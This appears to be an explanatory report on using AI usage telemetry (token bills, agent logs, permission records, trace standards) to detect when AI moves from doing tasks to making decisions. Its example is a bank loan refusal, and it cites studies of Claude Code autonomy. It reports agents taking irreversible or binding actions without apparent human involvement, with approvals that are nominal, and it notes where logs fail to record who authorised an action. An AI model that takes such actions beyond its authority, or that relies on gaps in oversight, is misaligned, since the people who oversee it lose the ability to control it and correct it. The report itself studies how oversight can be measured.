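# Can usage telemetry reveal when AI shifts from doing tasks to making decisions?

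## What it means for AI to decide, and what usage records contain

Usage telemetry is the set of records an AI system produces automatically while people use it. It includes how much text went in and out, which programs the system ran, how long each step took, which approvals people gave and, often, full transcripts. AI companies and their customers keep these records mainly to send bills, trace faults and catch misuse. Researchers also use them to study how work is changing, and might detect a shift from AI carrying out people's decisions to AI making some of the decisions itself. Much of the interest is in AI agents, which Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* as software systems that contain one or more AI models and take actions in some environment, such as a website or a company's database.

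Whether people should hand decisions to AI became a public dispute in November 2026. In *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios that a common view inside Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is that humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Unnamed sources described a consensus among some employees that people will, and in many cases should, hand over authority. Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in a February interview that people would want to turn things over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". According to the article, Amodei also expects many cases in which people will want to stay in charge even if they decide worse, and Anthropic says it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

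Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he favours surrendering human free will. He called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea", as Constantin reported in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will' to AI* (2026), but said his view was "mixed" on letting AI complete particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish. Mills reported in a follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), that Amodei thought more freedom for AI was clearly desirable in many such cases but would consider limits where AI builds more powerful AI or displaces workers too fast. Amodei complained that Axios had blurred the distinction between governance and particular tasks. Axios told Castro, in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), that it stood by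 its reporting.

An AI that sets tax policy is clearly making decisions and one that parks a car is clearly doing a task, but many decisions fall in between. Refusing a loan is a task that a bank completes thousands of times a month, and each refusal may determine whether the applicant's business survives. A bank could automate that task completely without anyone proposing that AI should govern anything. Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", and someone could check that claim, at least, against records of what the products do.

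### Four ways to refuse a loan

Suppose a self-employed driver asks a bank for a loan to replace a van. The file runs to forty pages and includes a missed payment from two years ago, with a letter explaining that the driver was in hospital at the time. The bank might use AI on this file in any of four ways:

1. The AI condenses the file to one page. A loan officer reads the page and refuses the loan.
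2. The AI condenses the file and recommends a refusal. The officer agrees.
3. The AI prepares the refusal itself, and the officer clicks to release it.
4. The AI refuses the loan and sends the letter. Nobody at the bank looks at the file.

The driver receives the same letter each time. What differs is who decided, and that depends on what one means by a decision.

A task is a piece of work with a goal, such as condensing the file. A decision is a choice among options that were really open, and it settles what happens next. It is consequential if it materially affects someone's money, health, liberty, work or safety, or an organisation's direction, as the refusal plainly does. Saying that an AI made a decision means that its output settled the matter and could have been different. It implies nothing about consciousness or intent.

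The AI makes a decision only if the options were really open. If the bank's managers have ruled that nobody with a missed payment in the past three years may borrow, the AI in the fourth arrangement applies a decision that people made when they wrote the rule. If no rule settles the case and the AI weighs the missed payment against the hospital letter, the AI decides. An automatic refusal is therefore not always an AI decision, and the AI may well have decided a refusal that a person clicked to approve.

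Conversely, software can make the decisions while people do nearly all the labour. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), gives the examples of ride-hailing and logistics, where software allocates and sequences the jobs and sets the performance targets while people do the driving.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analyzes about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, draws a further distinction between planning and execution decisions. Planning decisions concern what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished. Execution decisions concern how to carry out what has been decided, such as which files to change or which commands to run. In the bank example, whether to lend and what counts as adequate proof of income are planning decisions, while what to put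 on the summary page is an execution decision.

The division between planning and execution decisions suits programming better than lending. Suppose the AI in the first arrangement leaves the hospital letter out of its summary to save space. The officer still formally makes the only planning decision, but the AI's execution decision may have determined the outcome.

### Delegation and deference

People can hand a decision to AI knowingly or without quite noticing. Delegation is knowingly giving the AI authority to make a choice, as the bank does in the fourth arrangement. Deference is adopting the AI's choice while formally keeping the authority to choose, which can happen in the second and third arrangements.

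Tomašev and colleagues treat delegation as more than splitting work into parts, because it also assigns responsibility and authority and so affects who must answer for the result. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of how delegation to agents fails, uses the word more narrowly, to mean transferring authority to execute a task. Even this narrower delegation tends to transfer some decisions too. The study observes that people give agents vague instructions, and these leave agents more discretion. For example, an officer who tells an agent to deal with the weak applications knowingly delegates a task, and probably also hands over, with much less thought, the choice of which applications are weak.

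Deference is harder to identify because the person who defers keeps the same formal role. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), an essay by the technology executive Tony Bader, describes a credit officer who still approves every loan after an AI has ranked the options, summarised the evidence and set the default. Bader presents no measurements, but experiments have found even experts adopting an AI's choices, and economists described a plausible mechanism for such deference long before AI agents existed.

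*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, a superior and a subordinate must choose among several projects whose value neither knows at first. With effort, the superior learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. If the superior is informed, she picks the project she prefers. Otherwise, she approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because their interests partly overlap and a blind choice could be much worse. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E) × e, although the superior could overrule every proposal. Overload and urgency both reduce how much the superior learns, which shifts real authority to the subordinate without changing who has formal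 authority.

The model also implies that approvals are ambiguous evidence of who is deciding. Let α be the chance that both parties would prefer the same project. The superior then rejects an informed subordinate's proposal with probability E × (1 − α). A loan officer who studies half the files and agrees with the AI on 96% of them will overturn 2% of its proposals. An officer who has largely stopped deciding, and who studies only 4% of the files and disagrees with the AI on half of those, will also overturn 2%.

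The parallel with AI is imperfect. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate who has learned nothing admits it and recommends doing nothing, which is partly why it makes sense for the superior to approve proposals without reading them. A scoring system ordinarily returns a score for every file, including files unlike anything in its training data, so the bank has less reason than the superior to approve proposals unread.

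### Which choices, and at what stakes

AI use does not seem to divide neatly into tasks and decisions, because every task contains choices. Even a plain summary requires the AI to choose what to leave out, what to put first and whether to call a payment "missed" or "late". The number of decisions in a case depends on how finely one divides it, and an AI could make 99% of the choices in a loan file without making the most important one.

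Small choices can also add up. How an AI treats a blank income field matters little in one loan application. But if it treats the field the same way in 100,000 applications, it has in effect set part of the bank's lending policy, perhaps without anyone at the bank knowing.

Most of the literature no longer treats decision authority as something an AI either has or lacks. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), which deals with supply chains, describes it as a continuum along which people and AI agents can share responsibility. Feng and colleagues define five levels on such a scale by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The loan officer is close to an operator in the first arrangement, an approver in the third and at most an observer in the fourth. But these levels describe how developers designed an agent, and people do not always use it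 as designed. For example, an approver who releases a refusal every nine seconds is effectively an observer.

One can hope to measure which choices the AI made, what was at stake in them, and who could have chosen otherwise. These are narrower questions than whether the AI decides.

Tomašev and colleagues offer two useful measures of stakes: criticality, which is how severe the consequences of failure would be, and reversibility, which is how far the effects can be undone. Sending an email, unlike drafting one, is irreversible. They treat the amount of computing a task uses as part of a separate characteristic, cost, and a task can score high on cost but low on criticality and reversibility.

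The officer could have chosen otherwise only if they had the right to overrule the AI and enough time and information to find a reason to. Legal definitions of an automated decision similarly depend on how real the human involvement was.

### Five layers of record

Evidence on these points lies in five kinds of record, which different parties hold.

Billing data is the simplest usage record. Language models read and write text in tokens, fragments that average roughly three-quarters of an English word, and AI companies commonly charge by the token. The AI company and the paying customer both hold the token counts, usually broken down by model, account and date. These counts measure how much text the model read and wrote. If the driver's forty pages hold 20,000 words, reading them takes about 27,000 tokens, whatever the bank then does with the answer.

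The company that runs the model also holds provider logs, which contain customers' requests, the model's responses and the timing of each, subject to the privacy and retention terms the customer has agreed to. Anthropic used records of this kind to report that the median turn in Claude Code, meaning the work that follows one instruction, lasts around 45 seconds. Provider logs record how much the model was used and which actions it requested. If a log includes the text, a reader can also look for signs that the AI influenced the user, such as the user changing course after the AI objects. The logs usually don't show what the customer did with the output, and a bank that runs a downloadable model on its own machines leaves no provider log.

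Agent logs are more detailed about actions. A model acts by issuing tool calls, which are requests to run a program, read data or act in another system. The surrounding software carries out each request and returns the result. An agent log records the model calls, tool calls and results in order. Whoever operates the agent holds the log. That may be the bank or a software supplier, and for a product like Claude Code, the AI company may hold it too. Most tool calls only look something up, but some are binding actions, which take effect outside the AI system, such as a payment, a refusal or a deployment of new software. If the log also records whether a call needed a person's approval, it contains some evidence of authority.

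Workflow logs are the organisation's own records of who proposed, changed, approved and closed each case. The bank holds these logs, and kept similar records on paper long before it used AI. They mainly record formal authority. As the World Economic Forum essay puts it, "A final signature tells us who was accountable". The signature does not show who shaped the decision. Bader proposes also recording what the system ranked, filtered or presented as the default. This would document the system's opportunity to influence a decision, but not whether it did, because an officer may ignore a default.

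The last layer, real-world outcomes, includes whether the driver appealed, borrowed elsewhere or lost the business. This information is scattered among the bank, credit agencies, courts and the driver. AI companies generally lack it. Anthropic, for example, acknowledges that it cannot measure whether code from a session is used or discarded. Outcomes help establish what was at stake. They can also help estimate the AI's influence, but only with a comparison, such as between similar files that officers judged with and without the AI's recommendation, because no log records what an officer would have done otherwise.

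The table sets out what each layer would typically contain for the van loan.

| Layer | AI summarises | AI recommends | AI refuses after a click | AI refuses alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing data | About 27,000 tokens | Slightly more | Slightly more | Slightly more |
| Provider log | File and summary | File, summary and recommendation | File and a request to issue the refusal | File and a request to issue the refusal |
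| Agent log | Files read | Files read, recommendation saved | Refusal waits for approval, then runs | Refusal runs at once |
| Workflow log | Officer refused | Officer refused, AI proposal on file | Officer approved the refusal | System closed the case |
| Outcome | No loan | No loan | No loan | No loan |

Billing data barely differs across the four arrangements, and a provider log may look the same whether or not an officer had to click. The agent log and the workflow log distinguish the last two columns. But within the third column, an officer who went back to the file and weighed the hospital letter leaves almost the same entries as one who clicked without reading, except perhaps for how long the case stayed open on the screen.

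## Token counts and spending

Almost every organisation that pays for a language model already has a token bill, and some employers treat the totals as a measure of productivity.

### What a token bill contains

Billing records usually separate four kinds of token. Input tokens are everything the model reads, including instructions, documents and descriptions of the programs it may call. Output tokens are everything it writes. Reasoning tokens are the part of the output the model writes while working through a problem before answering. Cached tokens are input that the AI company has kept in processed form from an earlier request, and it usually charges much less for them.

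Envoy is an open-source program that routes network traffic. Its draft specification, *AI token usage (proto)*, counts reasoning tokens as part of output and cached tokens as part of input, so anyone who adds the input, output, cached and reasoning figures together counts some tokens twice. Envoy takes the counts from the AI company's responses and does not verify them. It also marks records for which it could recover only some of the data.

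The specification has no field for purpose, authority or outcome. The bank could not tell from such a record whether the tokens were used to refuse a loan or to plan an office event, whether the AI could send the letter itself, or whether the driver replaced the van.

*AgentX Methodology and Datasets* describes traces of Claude Code sessions published by SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies AI hardware. Users volunteered the sessions, and SemiAnalysis removed the prompts, the code, and the tool inputs and outputs. The traces still include the length and timing of each request and how much earlier text it reused. Engineers can use them to test how fast chips handle such work, but nobody could tell from them whether a session fixed a typo or deployed a payment system.

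### Ten thousand loan decisions for $270

Suppose the bank receives 10,000 applications a month, each as long as the driver's, and pays $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. At first, the AI writes an 800-token summary of each file and officers decide. The bank then lets the AI accept or refuse every application by itself. The AI no longer writes summaries, because no officer reads them. It returns only a short code, say five tokens long, which other software turns into a letter.

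The table compares these two arrangements with three variations. In one, the AI reasons for 2,000 tokens before deciding. In the other two, an agent takes six steps to write each summary and rereads the file at every step, with and without a 90% discount for cached tokens.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Input tokens | Output tokens | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summarises | Officers | 270 million | 8 million | $310 |
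| AI decides | AI | 270 million | 0.05 million | $270 |
| AI reasons, then decides | AI | 270 million | 20.05 million | $370 |
| AI summarises in six steps | Officers | 1,620 million | 8 million | $1,660 |
| AI summarises in six steps, with caching | Officers | 1,620 million | 8 million | $445 |

When the bank hands every refusal over to the AI, its token use falls by 3% and its spending falls by 13%. If it also turns on reasoning, spending rises by 19% instead. The largest increase in the table comes from a more elaborate way of writing summaries, in a case where officers still make every decision.

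The sums are also tiny. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, cites reports that Apple lets some software engineers use up to $300 of tokens a day. One of those engineers could spend more in a day than this bank spends on a month of lending decisions. Ranking departments or companies by token spending would therefore tend to put programming far above lending, regardless of the stakes.

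### Why token use changes when authority does not

Agents use many tokens because at each step they usually resend the model everything that has happened so far. The driver's file takes 27,000 tokens to read once and 162,000 to read six times. If every step adds a similar amount of new material, total input grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

Tool descriptions also add tokens. In *Making agentic token costs visible in production*, a guide from the monitoring company Datadog, Silva explains that agents often load a description of every available tool on each call, needed or not. A complex description can take hundreds or thousands of tokens. A bank that connected its agent to twenty more tools could therefore see its token use jump even if the agent never used them. Among Datadog's customers, tokens per request more than doubled in a year at the median and quadrupled at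 the 90th percentile.

Spending has risen too, despite lower prices. Elastic's *Why your AI bill tripled while token prices fell 75%* reports that both changes happened over about a year at organisations that run agents, which implies roughly twelve times as many tokens. Elastic also cites an audit of 30 engineering teams in which repeated context made up 62% of the bill. Elastic and Datadog both sell tools for monitoring these costs, so they have an interest in making the problem look serious, but repeated context is a simple mechanism that customers can check for in their own logs.

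Caching changes the bill but not the token count. SemiAnalysis reports that more than 95% of the input in its agentic coding data came from the cache. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, caching at that rate cuts the input bill by about 85%. Silva warns that changing the agent's tools mid-session can undo some of this saving. Spending may then jump even though the agent is doing the same work.

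Switching models or changing how hard a model reasons can change the token count. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a blog summary of work by Epoch AI's Jean-Stanislas Denain, describes a score on a hard mathematics test that once took 43 million output tokens. Eight months later, a newer model on a low reasoning setting matched that score with 5 million. Different models also divide the same text into different numbers of tokens, and Elastic cites a survey in which 81% of enterprises used three or more models.

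Even with the same model and settings, agents may retry failed steps or take a longer route. Elastic cites Stanford research in which the cost of the same coding task varied up to 30-fold between runs. A few unlucky runs could therefore raise a department's bill sharply, particularly if the department handles few cases.

### Staff who run up tokens on purpose

Employees can also deliberately inflate their token counts. In spring 2026, The Information reported that someone at Meta had built an internal leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" that tracked token use by more than 85,000 employees. According to The Decoder, these employees used 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million each, and competed for titles such as "Token Legend". Some left agents running for hours just to raise their numbers.

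The leaderboard went down two days after the story broke. Meta told Fortune (2026) that the employee who ran it had decided to take it down and that the company had not asked for this. Staff still had reasons to care about their token counts. Meta's head of personnel had told them that "AI-driven impact" would be a "core expectation" in 2026, and the company reportedly kept a separate, official token dashboard for software engineers.

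Similar reports came from companies other than Meta. In May, Fortune (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Amazon employees were running the company's internal AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a leaderboard, though it was unclear whether they gained much more than status. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, describes developers at Microsoft and Salesforce using up tokens to meet usage targets. The Decoder also quotes Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, which profits from token use, as saying he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer on $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 of tokens.

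Padding is a particular problem when looking for delegated decisions, because real delegation might also look like an agent running for hours without human input. Padding can also distort estimates made outside the company. Epoch AI used Meta's 60 trillion tokens as one guide to how many tokens the world's software engineers might demand if they all used AI as intensively. It calls its demand estimates highly uncertain, and nobody can tell from Meta's total how much of it was padding.

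### Cheaper results and more capacity

Spending is hard to compare across years because the cost of a given result is falling fast. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of Epoch AI research, tracks the cheapest way to reach fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. For example, the cost of answering PhD-level science questions with 75% accuracy fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

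If the same rate applied to lending, which it may well not, a bank whose bill stayed flat for a year could be processing 13 times as many applications. Roodman and Bye measured the lowest cost at which any available model reached a score, not what customers paid, and they caution that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for market costs. They also found that costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics but 7- to 10-fold in games, and that the decline for a given level of performance slowed as that level aged.

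A bank that always buys the most capable model could see its costs rise. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of five to ten a year, while the cost of running the most advanced models rises by a factor of three to eighteen. An analyst who wants to convert spending into an amount of work therefore needs to know which models the bank used and can't rely on a single price index.

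Capacity to run agents is also growing quickly. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines chip sales with an index of how well each chip runs AI models. The index covers memory and communication between chips as well as raw calculating speed, which matters because agents reread so much text. By this measure, capacity for agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while ordinary computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The estimate covers how much agent work the chips could do and doesn't measure how much they actually did.

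Epoch AI's study of a possible compute crunch uses a different method and shows how much such figures depend on the length of each request. It estimates that Nvidia's newest generation of chips could have produced 20 billion output tokens a second at the end of 2025 if each request contained 8,000 input tokens, but only 500 million if each contained 128,000. It also estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year and capacity about 3.4-fold.

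Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, project that the chips produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of top-tier agents at once. They use "agent" to mean one continuously running session of a model like those behind Claude Code. A session would count as one agent whether it spent the day summarising loan files or refusing loans.

These estimates suggest that a shortage of chips won't prevent organisations from handing consequential decisions to AI. Even Epoch AI's lower figure, with 1,000 tokens of output per request, amounts to half a million very long requests a second. That is about 43 billion a day, or around five for every person alive, and each could include a file more than four times as long as the driver's. A shortage could still raise prices, but each case costs only a few cents, so a bank would probably keep using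 AI to refuse loans long after programmers had begun to limit their use of agents.

### What token data is good for

The best argument for using token data is that a company that charges by the token has to count tokens, so a record exists even where nobody planned to measure anything. The counts also contain no customer text, which makes them easier to share with an auditor than transcripts. However, an employer's counts don't include employees' use of personal accounts, and a bank that runs a downloadable model on its own machines may have to set up its own counter.

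An analyst who takes some care can also compare token counts over time. Elastic recommends recording, for every agent run, the tokens in and out, the model, the number of retries and whether the task was completed. A bank could use these records to calculate tokens per completed case and compare similar cases. It should also record the reasoning setting and how much of the input came from the cache.

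Token counts per case can reveal changes that are hard to see in totals. In the lending example, total tokens fell by only 3%, but output per application fell from 800 tokens to five. An analyst could find this drop in minutes and would know from it that the AI had stopped writing summaries. The analyst would still have to ask whether the officers had gone back to reading the files themselves, started using another tool, or stopped seeing the applications at all.

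If a bank's lending department uses millions of tokens at three in the morning, when no officer is logged in, then probably nobody is approving the AI's steps as they happen. The AI may still not be making decisions, because it could be preparing summaries for officers to read at nine. A sudden rise in one department's token use might come from a new agent with authority to refuse loans, but Silva notes that spikes often come from bugs, such as an agent stuck in a loop. In either case, the sensible next step is to check the agent logs for those hours. Checking only rising use would miss a bank that let AI make every refusal while its token use fell, so analysts should also check some departments where use is flat or falling.

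Token counts most firmly establish what an AI did not do. If no account available to a bank's lending department used any tokens, no language model billed through those accounts decided its loans, although an older scoring system might have. The bank would also be wrong to tell a regulator that its AI reads every application in full if the files average 27,000 tokens and the model takes in only 3,000 per case.

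Once the analyst has ruled out a change of model, a rise in tokens is good evidence that AI is processing more text. Rapid growth in spending can also be good evidence of heavier use. For example, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, measured at list prices, has been doubling about every month, according to Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. But token and spending totals don't show what share of an organisation's decisions AI makes, or whether the people who approve its proposals have read them.

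## Run length, tool calls and permissions in agent logs

An agent log lists each step an AI took. To judge how much authority the agent had, an analyst needs to know what each tool call changed and who allowed it.

### One refusal, line by line

Suppose the bank's agent handles the driver's application and produces the log below. "Standing rule" means someone had configured the agent to make that kind of call without asking.

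| Line | Time | Tool call | Kind | Who allowed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14:02 | Open the application file | Read | Standing rule |
| 2 | 09:14:09 | Request a credit report | Read | Standing rule |
| 3 | 09:14:15 | Search the lending policy for "missed payment" | Read | Standing rule |
| 4 | 09:14:31 | Save a one-page summary | Draft | Standing rule |
| 5 | 09:14:40 | Save a refusal letter | Draft | Standing rule |
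| 6 | 09:14:44 | Set the application's status to "refused" | Binding action | Standing rule |
| 7 | 09:14:53 | Send the letter | Binding action | Officer, after 9 seconds |

Lines 1 to 3 gather information. Line 2 can also have side effects, because in some countries a full credit check leaves a mark that other lenders can see. Line 3 may matter more, because if the log also keeps the search result, an analyst can tell whether an existing rule settled the case or the agent weighed the missed payment itself.

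Lines 4 and 5 produce drafts, which have no effect until somebody uses them. In line 6, the agent refuses the loan under a standing rule. The officer's approval in line 7 covers only the letter and came nine seconds after the bank's system recorded the refusal. Someone who only looked for a human approval would find one and might conclude that the officer had refused the loan.

Coding agents already keep records of this kind. For every tool call, Claude Code logs whether the call was accepted or rejected and the source of that decision. According to Anthropic's documentation, the source can be the configuration, a hook (a script that runs automatically at that point), a permanent or temporary permission from the user, or a rejection or abort by the user. Permanent permissions should be counted separately, because the user approves the current call and delegates later ones. Claude Code's optional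 traces also record the wait for permission separately from the tool's running time, so an analyst could measure delays like the officer's nine seconds.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, logs whether the configuration or the user decided whether each tool call could run, according to *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (2026). At the start of each session, it also logs the approval policy and the sandbox mode, which limits what the agent can access. An analyst needs both settings because an agent in a tightly restricted sandbox may run without any approvals and still be unable to take a binding action.

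The number of tool calls is a poor guide to who decides. The bank's agent made seven calls, but it would have made 46, with the same authority, if it had opened the file's forty pages one at a time. If the bank withdrew the standing rule behind line 6, the officer would regain the formal power to decide, but the agent would still make seven calls.

Tool names can also mislead. An agent with command-line access can read a file or deploy a payment system, and the log may give both calls the same name. The details of the command would distinguish them, but Claude Code's traces redact those details by default. A bank could avoid much of this problem by giving its agent separate tools for drafting and for refusing. It could then count how many of last month's refusals the agent issued under a standing rule.

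### How long Claude Code runs

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined millions of interactions from Claude Code and from the company's public API, which customers use to build their own agents on Claude. Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but nearly all of them concerned software. The API data covered thousands of customers in many industries, but Anthropic could not reliably link their requests into sessions, so it studied 998,481 tool calls individually, each with its surrounding context. Claude classified the interactions because privacy rules kept staff from inspecting the underlying data.

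Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked in each turn before it finished, asked a question or the user stopped it. The median turn stayed between 40 and 55 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It then fell somewhat, and Anthropic suggests this may be because many new users joined and people returned from holiday projects to narrower work tasks.

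The rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests to Anthropic that better models were not the only cause and that users may have been learning to trust the tool. Among its own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled from August to December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The company concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. The staff figures fit that conclusion, but people also intervene less when there is less to correct, even if they watch just as closely.

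Longer runs could mean that users delegated more, that they set harder tasks, or that the agent spent more time waiting. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which uses Claude Code telemetry from customers of an engineering analytics company, gives some support to the waiting explanation. The 99.9th percentile run length was 94 minutes. In a small sample of the longest runs, the researchers found one agent that had run for over three hours because it was waiting for automated tests or repeating a scheduled check every ten minutes. They also saw the longest runs jump above 150 minutes after the release of a new model, Opus 4.7, before settling near 90. Anthropic found a smoother pattern in data from earlier months and different customers.

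Jellyfish Research reports that people supervised the long runs lightly, with 83% of the longest turns falling into its low-supervision group, compared with 9% of the shorter ones. This is weak evidence of delegation, because a very long turn could hardly score high on supervision as the study defines it. A turn ends when the user next does something, and supervision is the share of the turn in which a human is active.

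Run length can also change while authority stays fixed. Anthropic mentions a fast mode that generates text 2.5 times as quickly, which would cut a 45-minute run spent entirely on generating text to 18 minutes. In a log that counts all elapsed time, an agent may run longer because it lacks authority. If the bank's agent asks for permission to send a refusal at six in the evening and an officer answers at nine the next morning, the run lasts at least fifteen hours.

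An analyst can partly separate these explanations by subtracting waiting time and comparing similar cases. If the agent still runs longer, the analyst can then check whether it has gained standing permissions or begun taking new kinds of binding action. If it has done neither, harder work is the more likely explanation.

### Automatic approval and interruptions

Permission settings are better evidence of delegation than run length. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

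Anthropic attributes the two trends to a change in how people supervise. A new user approves each step and can stop the agent by declining one, while an experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. I think this explanation reconciles the trends, but they don't establish that it's correct.

 

The interruption rate is per turn, so if experienced users start longer turns, they will interrupt more of them even if they monitor each minute no more closely. They may also attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. They are also unusually heavy users. The study tracked users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by its publication had averaged about five a day.

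Many interruptions have little to do with who makes the decisions. In a sample of 500,000, Claude attributed 32% of interruptions to users supplying missing technical context or corrections, 17% to Claude being slow, stuck or doing too much, and only 5% to users changing the requirements. The interruption rate is therefore a poor substitute for an override rate, which is itself a flawed measure.

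Claude Code also stops on its own, and it asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of its stops, it gave the user a choice between approaches. The user then made a planning decision, but from options Claude had drawn up. An analyst would need the transcript to tell who made the other decisions in the session.

### Risky and irreversible actions

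In the API sample, 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions. About 73% of calls appeared to have a human in the loop, and 0.8%, or around 8,000 calls, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

These percentages are reassuring only if people were involved in the consequential calls. About 27% of calls had no apparent human involvement, enough to include every irreversible one, so the percentages don't show whether people approved all of the irreversible actions or none of them. Human involvement also fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones.

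The estimate of human involvement is probably too high. When Anthropic checked Claude's classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. The estimate can also miss human involvement, because a customer may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic cannot observe it.

Sampling individual calls also gives the most weight to agents that make the most calls. A coding agent that edits 300 files can appear in the sample 300 times, while a lending agent that refuses a loan in one call can appear only once. Software engineering accounted for nearly half the sample.

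Claude also scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and Anthropic averaged the scores over groups of similar calls. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy. Trading cryptocurrency for profit scored 2.2 for risk and 7.7 for autonomy, although Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real. The company suspects that many of the riskiest calls were tests. A call that only reads data, such as retrieving medical records, can do harm by exposing private information even if it involves no decision.

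Reversibility is also an imperfect guide to stakes. A classifier might reasonably label line 6 reversible, because the bank can change the driver's status back from "refused" in a second. But by the time the bank does so, the driver may have lost a month's work for lack of a van.

### Standing instructions on GitHub

Configuration files supplement logs of what agents did by recording what people set the agents up to do. Feng and colleagues treat an agent's autonomy as a deliberate design decision, separate from its capability, and people can write such decisions down in a configuration file.

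Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026), in *Who Delegates to AI?*, studied "skill" files on the code-sharing site GitHub. A skill file briefly describes a job and gives instructions that an agent can reuse. The researchers argue that such a file is better evidence of intended delegation than a chat, because someone who types a prompt may only be experimenting, whereas someone who writes standing instructions has made the AI part of how they work.

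The researchers began with 3.8 million files from 282,200 repositories. They kept 887,568 after removing files that were unavailable, too short, not in English, unrelated to work or duplicates. They then used a language model to measure how close each skill's description was in meaning to 17,951 task statements in O\*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations. Each task's score was its average similarity to all the skills, and each occupation's score was the average of its tasks' scores, weighted by importance.

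Among 748 occupations, computer programmers had the highest score (0.191) and oral surgeons the lowest (0.041). Scores rose with wages in occupations that require a bachelor's degree or less, but fell with wages in those that require a master's or more. Lee and colleagues cannot tell whether highly paid experts are unable to write their work down or prefer not to. A separate collection of about 53,000 skills gave similar results.

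The skill scores correlated more strongly with a measure of what AI could learn to do (0.56) than with observed use of Claude (0.26). The researchers suggest that people configure an agent only where it works reliably. Alternatively, both the skill scores and the capability scores may depend on how the task statements are worded.

The index measures how much an occupation's tasks resemble published skills, which is not the same as how much of the work people have delegated. Because it averages over every skill, one skill file that matched a lending task perfectly would add only about a millionth to that task's score. The files also don't list their authors' occupations, so a programmer could have written a skill for a technical writer's job. A bank is also unlikely to publish the instructions for its lending agent.

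Even the full text of a file cannot show whether anyone ran the agent, how often, or on what cases. The instructions might require a person's approval, but Lee and colleagues compared only the descriptions, and the permissions may be in another file. Detailed instructions can also mean that the AI decides less. If the bank's skill file specifies how to treat every kind of missed payment, people have kept most of the decisions while delegating the work.

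Configuration files are more informative if an organisation keeps old versions. The bank could then find the day somebody changed the permission for refusals from "ask" to "allow", who did it, and which applications it covered. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes a related method, which scores the code that runs an agent without running the agent. Either method can show what an agent was allowed to do, and the log can then show how often it did it.

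### What common trace standards record

A bank that uses agents from several suppliers needs their logs to share a format. The main candidate is OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation, including when it started and ended. Spans link to the operations that caused them, and linked spans form a trace.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends recording the tool's name, type and call number for each tool call. The arguments and results are optional, with a warning that they may contain sensitive information. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds the agent's identity, the conversation and token counts. The tool-call record has no standard field for who gave permission. The conventions moved to a separate repository in June 2026, and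 *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) found that they were still marked "Development" and had no official release as of 21 August.

TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI spec has an implicit reader* argues that OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI suit a developer looking for bugs better than an auditor, who needs evidence of authorisation and approval. Suppliers can add their own fields, as Claude Code and Codex do, but the values differ, with Claude Code recording "accept" where Codex records "approved". The identity of the person who made a request can also be missing. Anthropic warns customers not to rely on the user fields for this when Claude works in a shared channel under an organisation's own identity.

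### Tracing authority

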